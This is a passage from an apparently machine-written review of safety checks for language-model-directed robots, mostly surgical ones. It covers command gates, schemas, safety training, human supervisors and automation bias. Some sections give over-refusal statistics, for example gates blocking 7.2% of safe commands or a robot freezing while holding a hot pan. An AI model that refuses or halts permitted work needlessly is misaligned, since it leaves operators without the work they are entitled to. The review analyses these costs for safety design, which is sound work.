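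The Inspector scored high, but the rest of the system was weaker, and the robot as a whole was not reliable. In new scenes, the network selected only 37.5% of the rules that applied. Wu and colleagues also ran the whole system on 50 scenes in five groups of ten, letting it learn from each group before starting the next. A human reviewer confirmed that the final plan was safe and complete in two to five scenes per group, or 16 in all. Some of the other 34 may have ended harmlessly, with an incomplete plan or a call for help.

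### A gate with fixed stop words

Some gates make the safety decision without a language model. Muntean, Leba and Ionica (2026), in *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely*, built one for a voice-controlled exoskeleton arm, a powered frame that moves the wearer's own arm, and tested it on a computer model of an arm. Speech recognition software transcribes the spoken command, and a small language model sorts it into one of nine categories, such as "elbow up" or "stop". The gate then checks that the command is complete, the joint can move that far and the speed is within limits.

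The clearest before-and-after result in these experiments came from a small change in how stop commands were handled. In the first version, the language model had to interpret commands that mentioned both stopping and moving, and it sometimes responded to "stop moving the shoulder up" by raising the shoulder. This kind of failure occurred in 25 of 218 test phrases. The second version checks for a fixed list of stop words before the language model runs and gives them priority, and none of the 218 phrases failed.

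Fourteen people then used the system, making 2,705 attempts. The gate blocked an average of 22.5% of each person's attempts. Most of the blocked transcripts were incomplete or unrelated to the arm, and Muntean and colleagues calculate that the gate wrongly refused 2.02% of valid transcripts. That calculation starts from the transcript, so if the software misheard a good command and the gate refused it, the refusal counts as correct, though the user would consider it a mistake. Overall, the system accepted and verifiably understood 68.2% of attempts.

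They also report that the gate rejected all 366 off-topic utterances, but they found those utterances by searching the log of blocked attempts, so a perfect score was guaranteed. They acknowledge this and call for a separate test.

Muntean and colleagues' statement that the safety path has no probabilistic component is true of the gate but not of the speech recognition software in front of it, which is a neural network. That software can write "cheese" when the user says "cease". The system corrects known errors of this kind, but an unfamiliar one could still make it miss a spoken command to stop the arm, a problem that a physical stop button doesn't have.

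### Commands limited by a schema

Another approach is to limit what the language model can request. Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) did this in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, using a real robot arm that pours water, coffee beans and other contents between containers. Claude Sonnet 4 chooses what to pour and where, but it can only fill in a fixed form, called a schema, and never specifies a position or a path. Software rejects the form if a field is missing, a value such as the tilt angle is out of range, or the named object is not in the scene. If a request could refer to two cups, the system asks which one and stops if it gets no clear answer.

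Each accepted form starts a prepared motion routine. Before the arm moves, the software simulates the whole motion in a 3D model of the scene and rejects it if the arm cannot reach or would hit something. The table shows the average success rate over four pouring tasks, each tried ten times.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.5% |
| Fixed script, no language model | 50.0% |
| Language model without a fixed order of steps | 47.5% |
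| No return to a safe position between stages | 40.0% |
| No retries | 25.0% |

Retries mattered most because many failures were temporary. The software could not find a valid grasp or a clear path at first, but found one on another attempt. A system with this kind of check needs a useful next step after a rejection, such as trying again.

The experiment measures task success more than safety. Every version with a language model kept the schema and the collision check, so the results can't show how many accidents those checks prevented. In a separate test, the arm moved fruit into a bowl in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, it hit something while reaching for the fruit. The planned motion was collision-free in the 3D model, but the system had misjudged the object's position near the edge of the camera's view.

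A schema would partly suit the clip-and-cut task. The planner could request a clip on a named duct, and software would reject the request if the duct did not exist or the clip was outside the permitted section. The software could not detect a mislabelled duct, and the collision check would need to change to let surgical instruments touch tissue.

### Missed hazards and needless refusals

A check can always miss fewer hazards by refusing more commands. In the SafeGate tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted no unsafe commands but only ten of the 83 safe ones. SELP accepted most of the safe commands but also about a quarter of the unsafe ones, and only SafeGate did well at both accepting safe commands and rejecting unsafe ones.

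Even a modest rate of refusing safe commands becomes a problem when hazards are rare. If one command in 1,000 is unsafe and a gate blocks 7.2% of safe commands, as SafeGate did, staff will see about 72 needless refusals for every hazard it catches. If the gate checked each of the 17 tasks in the clipping and cutting phase separately, about 72% of operations would have at least one needless interruption, assuming independent errors. Staff might begin to approve everything or switch the gate off.

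Adding gates increases refusals. Two independent gates that each block 7.2% of safe commands would together block 13.9%. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, give the example of a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A gate that checks plans might apply a rule against hot objects near children and freeze the robot while it is still holding the pan. They suggest that the gate should first check whether the motion controller can keep a larger distance from the child, such as 1 metre instead of 0.3. If it can, the robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down.

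In surgery, too, refusing a cut before the instruments enter the patient does little harm, but a refusal halfway through leaves the surgeon with clips in place and tissue under tension. It would be better to put the strictest checks just before irreversible steps, and to let the robot finish or undo its current step.

### Separate guardrails or safer models

Researchers disagree about whether safety should come mainly from separate checks or from training the model itself. Kim and colleagues argue for separate checks. They propose one check on plans and another on movements, and every command must pass both. A limit on movement cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous in context, and a model that can interpret the context is too slow to prevent a collision. Training improves a model's usual behaviour, but without a separate check, nothing stops the action if the model fails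 in an unfamiliar situation. Serious accidents are also rare in training data. Their position paper reports no experiments, so the evidence has to come from systems like those above.

The exoskeleton provides some of the best evidence for checking commands before execution. Muntean and colleagues had repeated the "stop" examples 15 times in the training data, yet their language model still classified 40 of 200 "stop" phrases as "rest" in a written test. This error would move the arm back to its starting position instead of freezing it. The fixed word list prevents the error for phrases that contain a listed word.

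Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, make the case for training. They define the safety requirements, deliberately provoke unsafe behaviour in a vision-language-action (VLA) model, train the model to avoid it and then test the result. The training solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le b.$$

Here $J_R$ is the average reward for completing tasks, $J_C$ is the average cost of safety violations and $b$ is the permitted cost. Papernotes' *SafeVLA*, a summary of the paper, reports an 83.58% reduction in the cost of violations and a 3.85% gain in task success. No written rule could cover every scene and task in advance, and *SafeVLA* reports that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar ones.

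The usual objection is that the constraint applies to an average. If cutting the wrong duct has a cost of 1, a robot that does so once in 100 operations satisfies a limit of 0.01. Hu and colleagues, who built the collision filter for VLA models described earlier, similarly argue that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is moving.

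In favor of training, *SafeDojo* (2026) points out that stepping in at run time does not teach the model to avoid danger over a long task. Hu and colleagues' results support this, since their filter lowered the success rate on the longest tasks. A model that had learned to avoid obstacles would need fewer corrections.

Training methods are also improving. *ShieldVLA* (2026) addresses a weakness of soft penalties, which can leave some violations or make a model too cautious. It estimates the region from which the robot can stay safe, rewards task progress inside that region and trains the robot to recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, this reduced a measure of safety violations by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. The gain is substantial, but it also means that SafeVLA had left many violations. Training has a practical limit in surgery,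 where a robot cannot learn to avoid the common bile duct by cutting it in patients. Li and colleagues note in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that physical trials are expensive and that unsafe exploration can do damage.

Google DeepMind trains and tests its models for safety and also uses separate safeguards. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, examines whether models can recognize dangers such as a robot handing hot coffee to a child. A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the separate physical and operational safeguards and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover.

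This combination makes the most sense for surgery. The clip rule is easy to state, and breaking it can cause serious harm, so there is little reason to rely on training alone to enforce it. Training is more useful for hazards that nobody has written down.

### One model judging another

Layers of protection help most when they fail in different cases. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous cut in 1% of operations and a gate misses 2% of dangerous cuts. If the two errors are independent, one dangerous cut gets through in every 5,000 operations. If inflamed tissue causes both models to err, so the gate misses half of the dangerous cuts, one gets through in every 200 operations.

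A gate that uses a language model may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Kim and colleagues say that a guardrail should not share weights or training with the model it checks, and should share as little data as possible. They admit that this is hard, because models from different companies may learn from the same data and fail in the same ways. In RoboGuard's experiments, GPT-4o powered both the planner and the guardrail. The two received different information, which protects against a misleading instruction but not against a mistake that GPT-4o tends to make in general. Wu and colleagues used a different model for their Inspector, but GPT-5.5 both wrote the plans and approved the corrections that trained the Inspector.

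Judging what a robot has done is also difficult. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li and colleagues) cites a test of 13 detectors, based on vision-language models, that judged whether a robot had handled an object successfully. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector recognizes, so guessing would score 0.5. At 0.77, a detector that recognized both equally well would accept 23% of the clips of failed attempts as successes.

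A model's judgment can still be useful if its authority is limited. In *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a vision-language model may help choose between objects that fit the command equally well, but it cannot overrule the geometric checks. A surgical system could go further and let the model only block actions. The model could stop a cut because a clip looked open, but it could not authorize the cut if a sensor showed that the clip had not closed.

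## Trials on phantoms, tissue and animals

Researchers have also let language models direct real surgical robots, mostly on tissue from dead animals or on phantoms, which are artificial models of body parts. These trials expose problems that written tests miss, such as a needle that slips or an arm that stops slightly short of its target. Most measured whether the robot finished its task, so they give more evidence about the planner than about the checks on its decisions.

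### How SRT-H corrects itself

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot, performed the longest surgical procedure of the group. Kim and colleagues trained it on recordings from more than 30 pig gallbladders. It then succeeded on eight new ones, completing 17 tasks on each without human correction.

The robot's planner issues a new instruction every three seconds, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment. It uses the five most recent endoscope frames to decide whether to continue the task or switch to one of 18 corrective movements. The lower-level model also receives images from the wrist cameras and produces about two seconds of movement.

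The ability to recover comes from a second set of recordings, in which the operator deliberately missed a grasp, misaligned the grippers or otherwise put the robot in a bad position, and then demonstrated the recovery. Kim and colleagues set the correction flag to "false" for ordinary recordings and "true" for recoveries, so the lower model learned to treat the two cases differently.

The robot must be able to recover from errors because the planner is often slightly wrong. The planner chose the right task 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time and picked the right correction 70% of the time. With a decision every three seconds and errors spread evenly, it would choose a wrong task about every 100 seconds and set a wrong flag about once a minute. Most of these errors should do little harm because a new instruction replaces the old one three seconds later, but a new instruction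 can't undo a wrong cut.

Self-correction is also not an independent check, because the same model that may have chosen the wrong step decides whether anything has gone wrong. It works only from endoscope images, with no list of completed steps, so it has no other way to detect an open clip that looks closed from the camera's angle. Engineers could fairly easily add a validator for the clip rule between the two models, because the planner already expresses each task in a short standard phrase.

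### The people around the robot

During the eight operations, SRT-H paused whenever it needed a new clip or a different tool, and someone loaded the clip or swapped the tool by hand, as a surgical nurse would. The robot cannot cut while it is holding the clip applier, whatever command the planner issues, so a nurse can prevent a premature cut by inspecting the clips before fitting the scissors. This safeguard would be lost if the robot changed its own tools.

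A surgeon can also override the planner with a spoken correction. Nobody needed to in the eight operations, so these tests don't show how quickly a surgeon would notice a mistake or how well the robot would respond to a correction.

In a preliminary comparison, the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, but it moved its instruments less, and did so more smoothly. The team had modified the robot's instruments to make the motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore did not measure how well the robot's clips closed.

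Similarly, a clip could meet the usual definition of success and still leak once bile flows through the duct. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates robot policies for the same tasks in a learned simulator, counts the first clip as a success if it stays on the tube after the applier opens. It counts the cut as a success if the scissors close between the second and third clips.

### What eight successes can show

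Suppose a robot fails in a proportion $p$ of operations. If the operations are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For eight operations, the bound is about 31%, because a robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have a 5% chance of completing eight without a failure.

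| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show that a robot causes fewer major bile duct injuries than surgeons do, researchers would need 831 trials with no failures if they use the higher estimate of the surgeons' rate (0.36%), or 1,996 if they use the lower one (0.15%). Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials with no failures, or about 4,740 with one. Surgeons in the United States remove that many gallbladders in two or three days, but a laboratory is unlikely to prepare thousands of pig specimens.

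Counting tasks instead of operations makes the sample look larger. SRT-H completed 136 tasks in a row, which would give an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per task if the tasks were independent. They are not, because tasks on the same gallbladder share anatomy and lighting. A successful grasp is also weak evidence that the next cut will succeed. The robot made only 16 cuts, and even if those were independent, the bound would be 17% per cut.

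The bound applies only to operations like those in the trial. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, the Johns Hopkins team changed the robot's starting position and added blood-like dye that altered the look of the tissue, and the robot coped with both. But trials on healthy pig gallbladders, however many, cannot establish how often the robot would fail on an inflamed human one.

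### Jaw and face bones

In *LL-MAROCO*, Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-4 to plan bone cuts. Technicians marked the cuts on a CT scan. ChatGPT-4 then wrote the sequence of steps, such as moving the saw to a marked point, switching it on and cutting to the next point. Each step could contain only one action, one object and one position. After someone approved the text, a neural network combined it with camera images to predict the path of the saw.

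During the cut, the system halted if the saw strayed by more than 2 mm, and the operator could press an emergency stop. In 400 runs on resin skulls, the robot completed 174 of 200 Le Fort I osteotomies, which free the upper jaw, and 184 of 200 genioplasties, which reshape the chin. The 42 failures are a combined count of automatic halts, emergency stops, and runs in which the arm was obstructed or reached an extreme joint position, so some may be cases where a safeguard worked.

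The robot followed its predicted path with an average error of 0.24 mm, but its path differed from the surgeon's by an average of 1.46 mm, and by 1.98 mm in the worst of ten trials. The paper's abstract swaps the two averages. The monitor probably compares the saw's position with the predicted path. If so, it can detect when the arm drifts from that path, but not when the path itself is in the wrong place.

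ChatGPT-4's plans were worse when the prompt gave more background. Two surgeons rated how well its plans for ten patients fitted the anatomy. Plans from prompts with a moderate amount of context averaged 4.85 out of 5, while those from a full clinical description averaged 2.9. With the longer description, the model mistook a broad ridge of bone for a specific cutting path.

The published example of a good plan also has a questionable step. After the first cut, the saw switches off at the left molars and moves to the right side of the nose without first returning to the safe position. This matters little on a bare resin skull, but in a patient the saw could hit the lips or cheeks. A surgeon who wanted the saw to withdraw between cuts could write that as a rule, and a validator would then reject this plan.

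### Needles, blood and the camera

In *SUFIA* (Moghani, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the plan and the Python code that moved a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. The code could call a function to check whether an object was where the plan expected it, and the model could then replan. Another function returned control to the surgeon if the model could not find an object or work out how to continue. The surgeon could later tell the model to resume. Because the model decides when to call these functions, they offer little protection when it is confidently wrong.

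On a tissue phantom, the robot lifted a needle in all ten trials but passed it from one arm to the other in only five. Two of the failures were planning errors. The other three happened during execution, when the grippers did not always reach their commanded positions. The same handover had succeeded in nine of ten simulated trials, which is a reason to be cautious about simulated surgical scores in general.

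When a robot removes blood, the order can matter more than the movement. In *From Decision to Action in Surgical Autonomy*, Zargarzadeh, Mirzaei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4V rank several pools of blood while a separately trained controller moved the suction tool. The software gave the controller only the pool whose turn it was. In one example, GPT-4V ranked a clotted pool second. When the prompt included a guideline to treat active bleeding first, then larger pools, then clots, it ranked that pool last. A wrong ranking would go straight to the controller, although a person could add guidance to the prompt. All four test scenes were simulations, so the system remains untested on real blood.

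A camera is a less dangerous instrument for a language-directed robot to control. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested six requests on a phantom, ten times each. The robot focused on a target every time but levelled the horizon only five times. It obeyed "stop" every time, but with only ten trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 26%. The same learned policy handles both stopping and moving, so the surgeon needs a stop button that bypasses it.

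### MedVLA's two checks

In *MedVLA*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2026) limited their model to seven functions, including focusing the camera, aligning a needle, inserting it and making an emergency stop. The robot had to pass a needle with a tip about 10 micrometres wide through a 30 by 50 micrometre hole in a flexible electrode, the kind surgeons implant in the brain.

A gate checks every function the model requests. It first confirms that the function is on the list, then that the robot's current state permits it. It allows insertion, for example, only if the needle is aligned and the camera image is sharp enough. If the function fails either check, the robot makes an emergency stop, tests its hardware, sounds an alarm and hands control to the operator. It does not look for another plan, which is reasonable in a bench test but could cause problems when a needle is already in a patient.

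With MedVLA, the robot succeeded in 95 of 100 trials when it could make up to six decisions per trial, and in 73% when it could make only three. The extra decisions let it realign the needle before inserting it. Of two general VLA models, OpenVLA succeeded in 8 of 100 trials and π0 in 15. With five failures in 100 trials, the upper bound on MedVLA's failure rate is about 10%.

The evidence for the gate itself is much weaker. In more than 500 test runs without the robot, it rejected only two requests, both for functions that do not exist. The check on the robot's state never rejected anything, so these runs do not show whether it would stop a premature insertion. Xie and colleagues did not run the robot with the gate switched off because a bad command could have damaged the equipment. They could still test the gate safely by sending it deliberately wrong requests and counting how many it lets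 through.

Each decision takes about ten seconds. This delay is acceptable when nothing on the bench moves, but a living brain moves with every heartbeat and breath.

### A humanoid assistant with three safety layers

In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid robot that fetches supplies in a mock operating room and hands them to the surgeon. A language model plans the deliveries, and a vision-language-action model controls the grasping and handover. The planner may predict the surgeon's next step and have the robot fetch something early, but it cannot treat the prediction as fact. For example, if the surgeon must finish disinfecting the skin before receiving gauze, the robot holds the gauze back until speech or camera images confirm that the disinfection is finished.

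| Safety layer | What it responds to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Distance from the surgeon's protected area | Slows the robot, then stops it at the boundary |
| Handover | A vision-language model's judgment that the robot and surgeon are too close | Interrupts the handover and moves away |
| Run-time supervisor | Abnormal force, excessive joint speed or persistent shaking | Stops the robot until someone deliberately restarts it |

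The supervisor can override the other two layers. This makes sense because the supervisor depends on the robot's own force and joint sensors and does not need to interpret the scene.

The robot delivered the right object in 14 of 15 single-item trials and completed 6 of 7 longer tasks with several items. When the surgeon changed the order of the deliveries partway through, the language model allowed the robot to succeed in 13 of 16 trials, while a conventional script with fixed states failed all 16.

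There were far fewer safety trials. When a hazard was outside the cameras' view, the robot responded protectively 40% of the time without the supervisor and 100% of the time with it. If each version had five trials, that is two and five successes, and the upper bound on the failure rate with the supervisor is 45%. If the supervisor made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about one time in 12.

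The force sensors triggered a response in 20 milliseconds, whereas the vision-language model took 4.8 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 1.2 metres in those 4.8 seconds. The force sensors respond only after the robot has touched something, so the robot also has to move slowly near people.

### What removed tissue leaves out

A gallbladder on a laboratory bench has no blood flow, so if a clip fails to close the artery, the cut end does not bleed and the trial may still count as a success. In a patient, blood could cover the duct within seconds, when the planner needs a clear image. Red dye changes the colour of the scene but does not keep flowing or pool over the clips as blood would.

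The tissue on the bench also stays still between camera images. If a patient's breathing moved the duct at 3 mm per second, the duct could move 6 mm during one of SRT-H's two-second movements, enough to put a clip or a cut in the wrong place. Fat, other organs and smoke from heated instruments can also block the view, so the planner might have to choose a step based on five frames that show very little.

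Some harm also takes days to appear. A surgeon may discover a bile leak only after the patient has gone home, and tissue outside a living body cannot heal, become infected or leak in this way.

### Live animals without a language model

Surgical robots had already operated on live animals without language models. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) performed keyhole surgery on a pig in 2022, according to OR Manager (2025). It stitched pieces of bowel together under human supervision. STAR used an endoscope with 3D imaging and followed near-infrared markers on the tissue. A conventional planner calculated the stitches, and hand-written software set the order of the steps.

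STAR worked in a living body, and engineers can read and check the software that ordered its steps, but it needed markers and tightly controlled conditions. SRT-H needs no markers and can recover in ways nobody programmed step by step, but its eight successes were all on removed tissue. Neither experiment shows how a language-based planner would perform in a living animal.

A more recent experiment suggests that the move could be difficult. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to remove the appendix from live rabbits. The robot, which did not use a language model, completed three of four operations. In the fourth, a safety limit on the joints stopped the arm before the learned policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week without visible complications.

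The surgeon had a larger role than in SRT-H. He or she placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the robot which of four phases came next, and could take over at any time. The heated cutting tool received current only if five conditions were met: the policy's request was strong enough, the request occurred twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed, and the operator had released a separate lock. The jaws were closed at every recorded moment when the policy controlled the cutting.

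Yee and colleagues had planned to let software recognize the phase from the endoscope images, which is close to what SRT-H's planner does. In the live rabbits, the software's prediction matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing among four phases. In simulation, replacing the correct phase with the software's prediction had already cut the success rate from 81% to 25%. SRT-H's planner is a different model with different training, so it might do better, but its 97% accuracy was measured on removed tissue and doesn't show how accurate it would be in live animals.

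A planner's accuracy on recorded images is poor evidence that the whole robot will behave safely. In the rabbit project, as the researchers let training change more of the image-processing network, its predictions on recorded operations became more accurate, but the share of simulated runs with dangerous pressure at the entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

Surgeons controlled the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs in 2026, as Cockerill (2026) reports in *World First*. No planner made the decisions, so the operations tested the hardware and the surgeons' control of it.

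### From animals to the first patients

The next useful trial for a planner like SRT-H's would be on live animals, with a surgeon ready to take over and a separate check on the clip rule. Researchers could deliberately introduce smoke or block the lens and test whether the robot stops safely. They could also follow the animals long enough to find leaks. Such trials would still leave out much of what makes human operations difficult, including gallstones, repeated inflammation and scars from earlier surgery.

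The first studies in people would add these conditions, along with a real operating team and long-term results. It makes sense to start with a task that involves no cutting, such as controlling the camera. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports that in live trials, a robot that controlled the camera throughout whole soft-tissue operations gave better views and a lower reported workload than a human assistant did.

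Early human studies will be too small to establish a low injury rate. Even if none of 30 patients were injured, the upper bound on the injury rate would be 9.5%. Researchers can learn more from each operation by recording every takeover by the surgeon and every command that a gate refused, including whether the surgeon agreed with the refusal, because these events are much more common than injuries.

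Researchers can also run the planner silently while a surgeon operates and compare its proposed steps with what the surgeon does. This could cover thousands of operations without putting a patient at risk, though regulators might not accept the records in place of a trial. It would show how often the planner proposes a cut too early or names the wrong duct. It could not test how the robot recovers from its own mistakes, because the surgeon would be making all the movements.

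## Studies of people who approve or stop the robot

In the rabbit operations, the surgeon chose each phase, watched the arm and finished one operation by hand. A person working with a language-based planner can approve a plan before the robot starts, watch the robot move and stop it if necessary, or respond when the robot requests help.

| Job | Time available | Information needed | Skill needed |
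|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Minutes before the operation, seconds during it | The steps, the structure each one applies to and a current image | Enough knowledge of the procedure to notice a missing or misdirected step |
| Supervising and stopping | Less time than the robot needs to do harm | A live view, the robot's next movement and the safe way to stop it | Sustained attention, and the ability to finish the task by hand |
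| Answering a question | As long as the robot can safely wait | The options, and what separates them | Knowledge of what the operation is meant to achieve |

Most of the evidence is about approving decisions, and it comes mainly from studies of doctors who received a diagnosis from a computer. That task is quite different from a surgeon's approval of a robot's plan.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

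Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using and critiquing AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

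Doctors offered sound advice from the model scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Three of the six recommendations given to the faulty-advice group were correct, so the loss on the other three was probably larger, perhaps 28 points if the correct ones did not lower scores. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

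The effect can be much stronger with images. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
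|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group made mistakes more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that training protected radiology residents from such mistakes, though only 20 residents took part.

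A wrong answer can be harder to reject when it comes with evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites documents, rated whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

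In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one source did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may also have been more convincing in other ways. A planner offers the same kind of support when it writes "both clips are closed" beside a sharp image of two closed clips. A reviewer could confirm that the image matches the sentence and overlook that the clips are on the wrong duct.

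Other trials found less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worked with and without an AI system that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 of those 120 met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors in real clinics had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. That check would detect general copying, but it doesn't show how doctors respond when an assessment is wrong.

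### Reviewing a plan

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people judge plans written in PDDL. People judged the plans more accurately when the language model explained them. Letting the model refine its plan showed some potential to raise trust but did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's judgments. This is a concern for a safety check, because people could trust a plan more without being better at judging it.

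In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people could edit a language model's plans for everyday tasks before a simulated assistant carried them out. Some participants missed faulty steps they were supposed to fix. The researchers suggest that people may easily overlook wrong but convincing steps. Since a validator can check the order of the steps, a surgeon would do better to check whether the label "cystic duct" is on the right tube.

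### From written cases to the operating room

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of doctors and language models use written cases. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and could reread the text or look things up, whereas a surgeon approving a cut may have a few seconds and a moving image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify, so surgeons may defer more when a duct is buried in inflamed fat than doctors do when reading a clear written case.

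Surgeons know the order of the steps from performing them, so they should notice a cut planned before the last clip is placed. They are less likely to notice that the plan targets the wrong duct, because the visual illusion behind most bile duct injuries could mislead both the planner and the surgeon reviewing it.

The mammography experiment is the closest match because its readers judged images, but 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A planner in clinical use would have to be wrong far less often, and rare errors may be harder to notice because the reviewer stops expecting them. Wrong advice would probably mislead surgeons too, since it has misled doctors in several different tasks, but nobody can convert 14 points on a written test into a number of missed cuts. Researchers could measure the size of the effect in surgery by planting errors in a planner's proposals for recorded operations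 and counting how often surgeons approve them.

### Taking over from a moving robot

A supervisor needs time to notice a problem, decide to step in and act. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, cite times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers to take over a self-driving car when nothing is urgent. In that time, a tool tip moving at 8 mm/s would travel between 15 mm and about 20 cm. A surgeon who is already watching should be faster than a distracted driver. But scissors can close in under a second, so a supervisor can prevent a wrong cut only by reacting as they approach, before they start to close. For irreversible steps, requiring approval beforehand protects better than a stop button.

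In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. The robot got into difficulty at places the researchers had chosen, and participants could send it to a new position once per tunnel. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself.

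Waiting for a robot to correct itself does little harm when the worst outcome is a stuck robot. In surgery, a supervisor who has watched the robot correct a dozen missed grasps might also wait when it approaches the wrong duct. Only five of the 27 participants were experienced, so the finding should be tested in a larger study with surgeons.

Luz, Mueller and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which a machine stops the person, in a 2010 experiment reported in *Automation in Surgery*. They had 14 novices, mostly medical students, drill into the bone behind the ear of an artificial skull, once unaided and once with a system that stopped the drill near nerves and vessels.

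| Measure | Unaided | With automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average duration | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Workload, on a scale from 0 to 21 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Frustration, on the same scale | 6.4 | 15 |
| Time to respond to a test sound | 1.04 seconds | 1.15 seconds |

All three injuries fell on the unaided side, but that would happen one time in eight even if the stop made no difference, so the result is promising but weak. The extra workload seems to have come largely from stops unrelated to anatomy, such as when the tracking camera lost sight of the drill. Participants could not easily find out why the drill had stopped without looking up from the microscope. Their heart rates were lower with the system, so the protection may have calmed them even while the interruptions annoyed them.

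Automation that interrupts people less can reduce their workload. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) lists several user studies in which robots that moved the camera or suctioned blood made the work less demanding. But a lower workload doesn't show that a surgeon would notice a mistake, and the surgeon may even be paying less attention.

Taking over can also be physically slow, so a supervisor's reaction time is only part of the takeover time. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a surgeon at a console typically sits 2 to 5 metres from the patient, and the narrow view may delay the surgeon in noticing that the patient is deteriorating. The surgeon can act at once if the console controls are enough, but if bleeding requires open surgery, the team must first detach the robot, which restricts access to the patient. Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues (2026),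 in *When seconds matter*, warn that this can delay life-saving treatment in unprepared teams.

### How a robot can decide when to ask

If the robot can detect when it is uncertain, the surgeon does not have to catch every problem by watching. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set the threshold for asking for help, whereas SafeGate's deferral rule depends on the model's own judgment. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced the method to language-based robot planning in *Robots That Ask For Help*, with a system called KnowNo.

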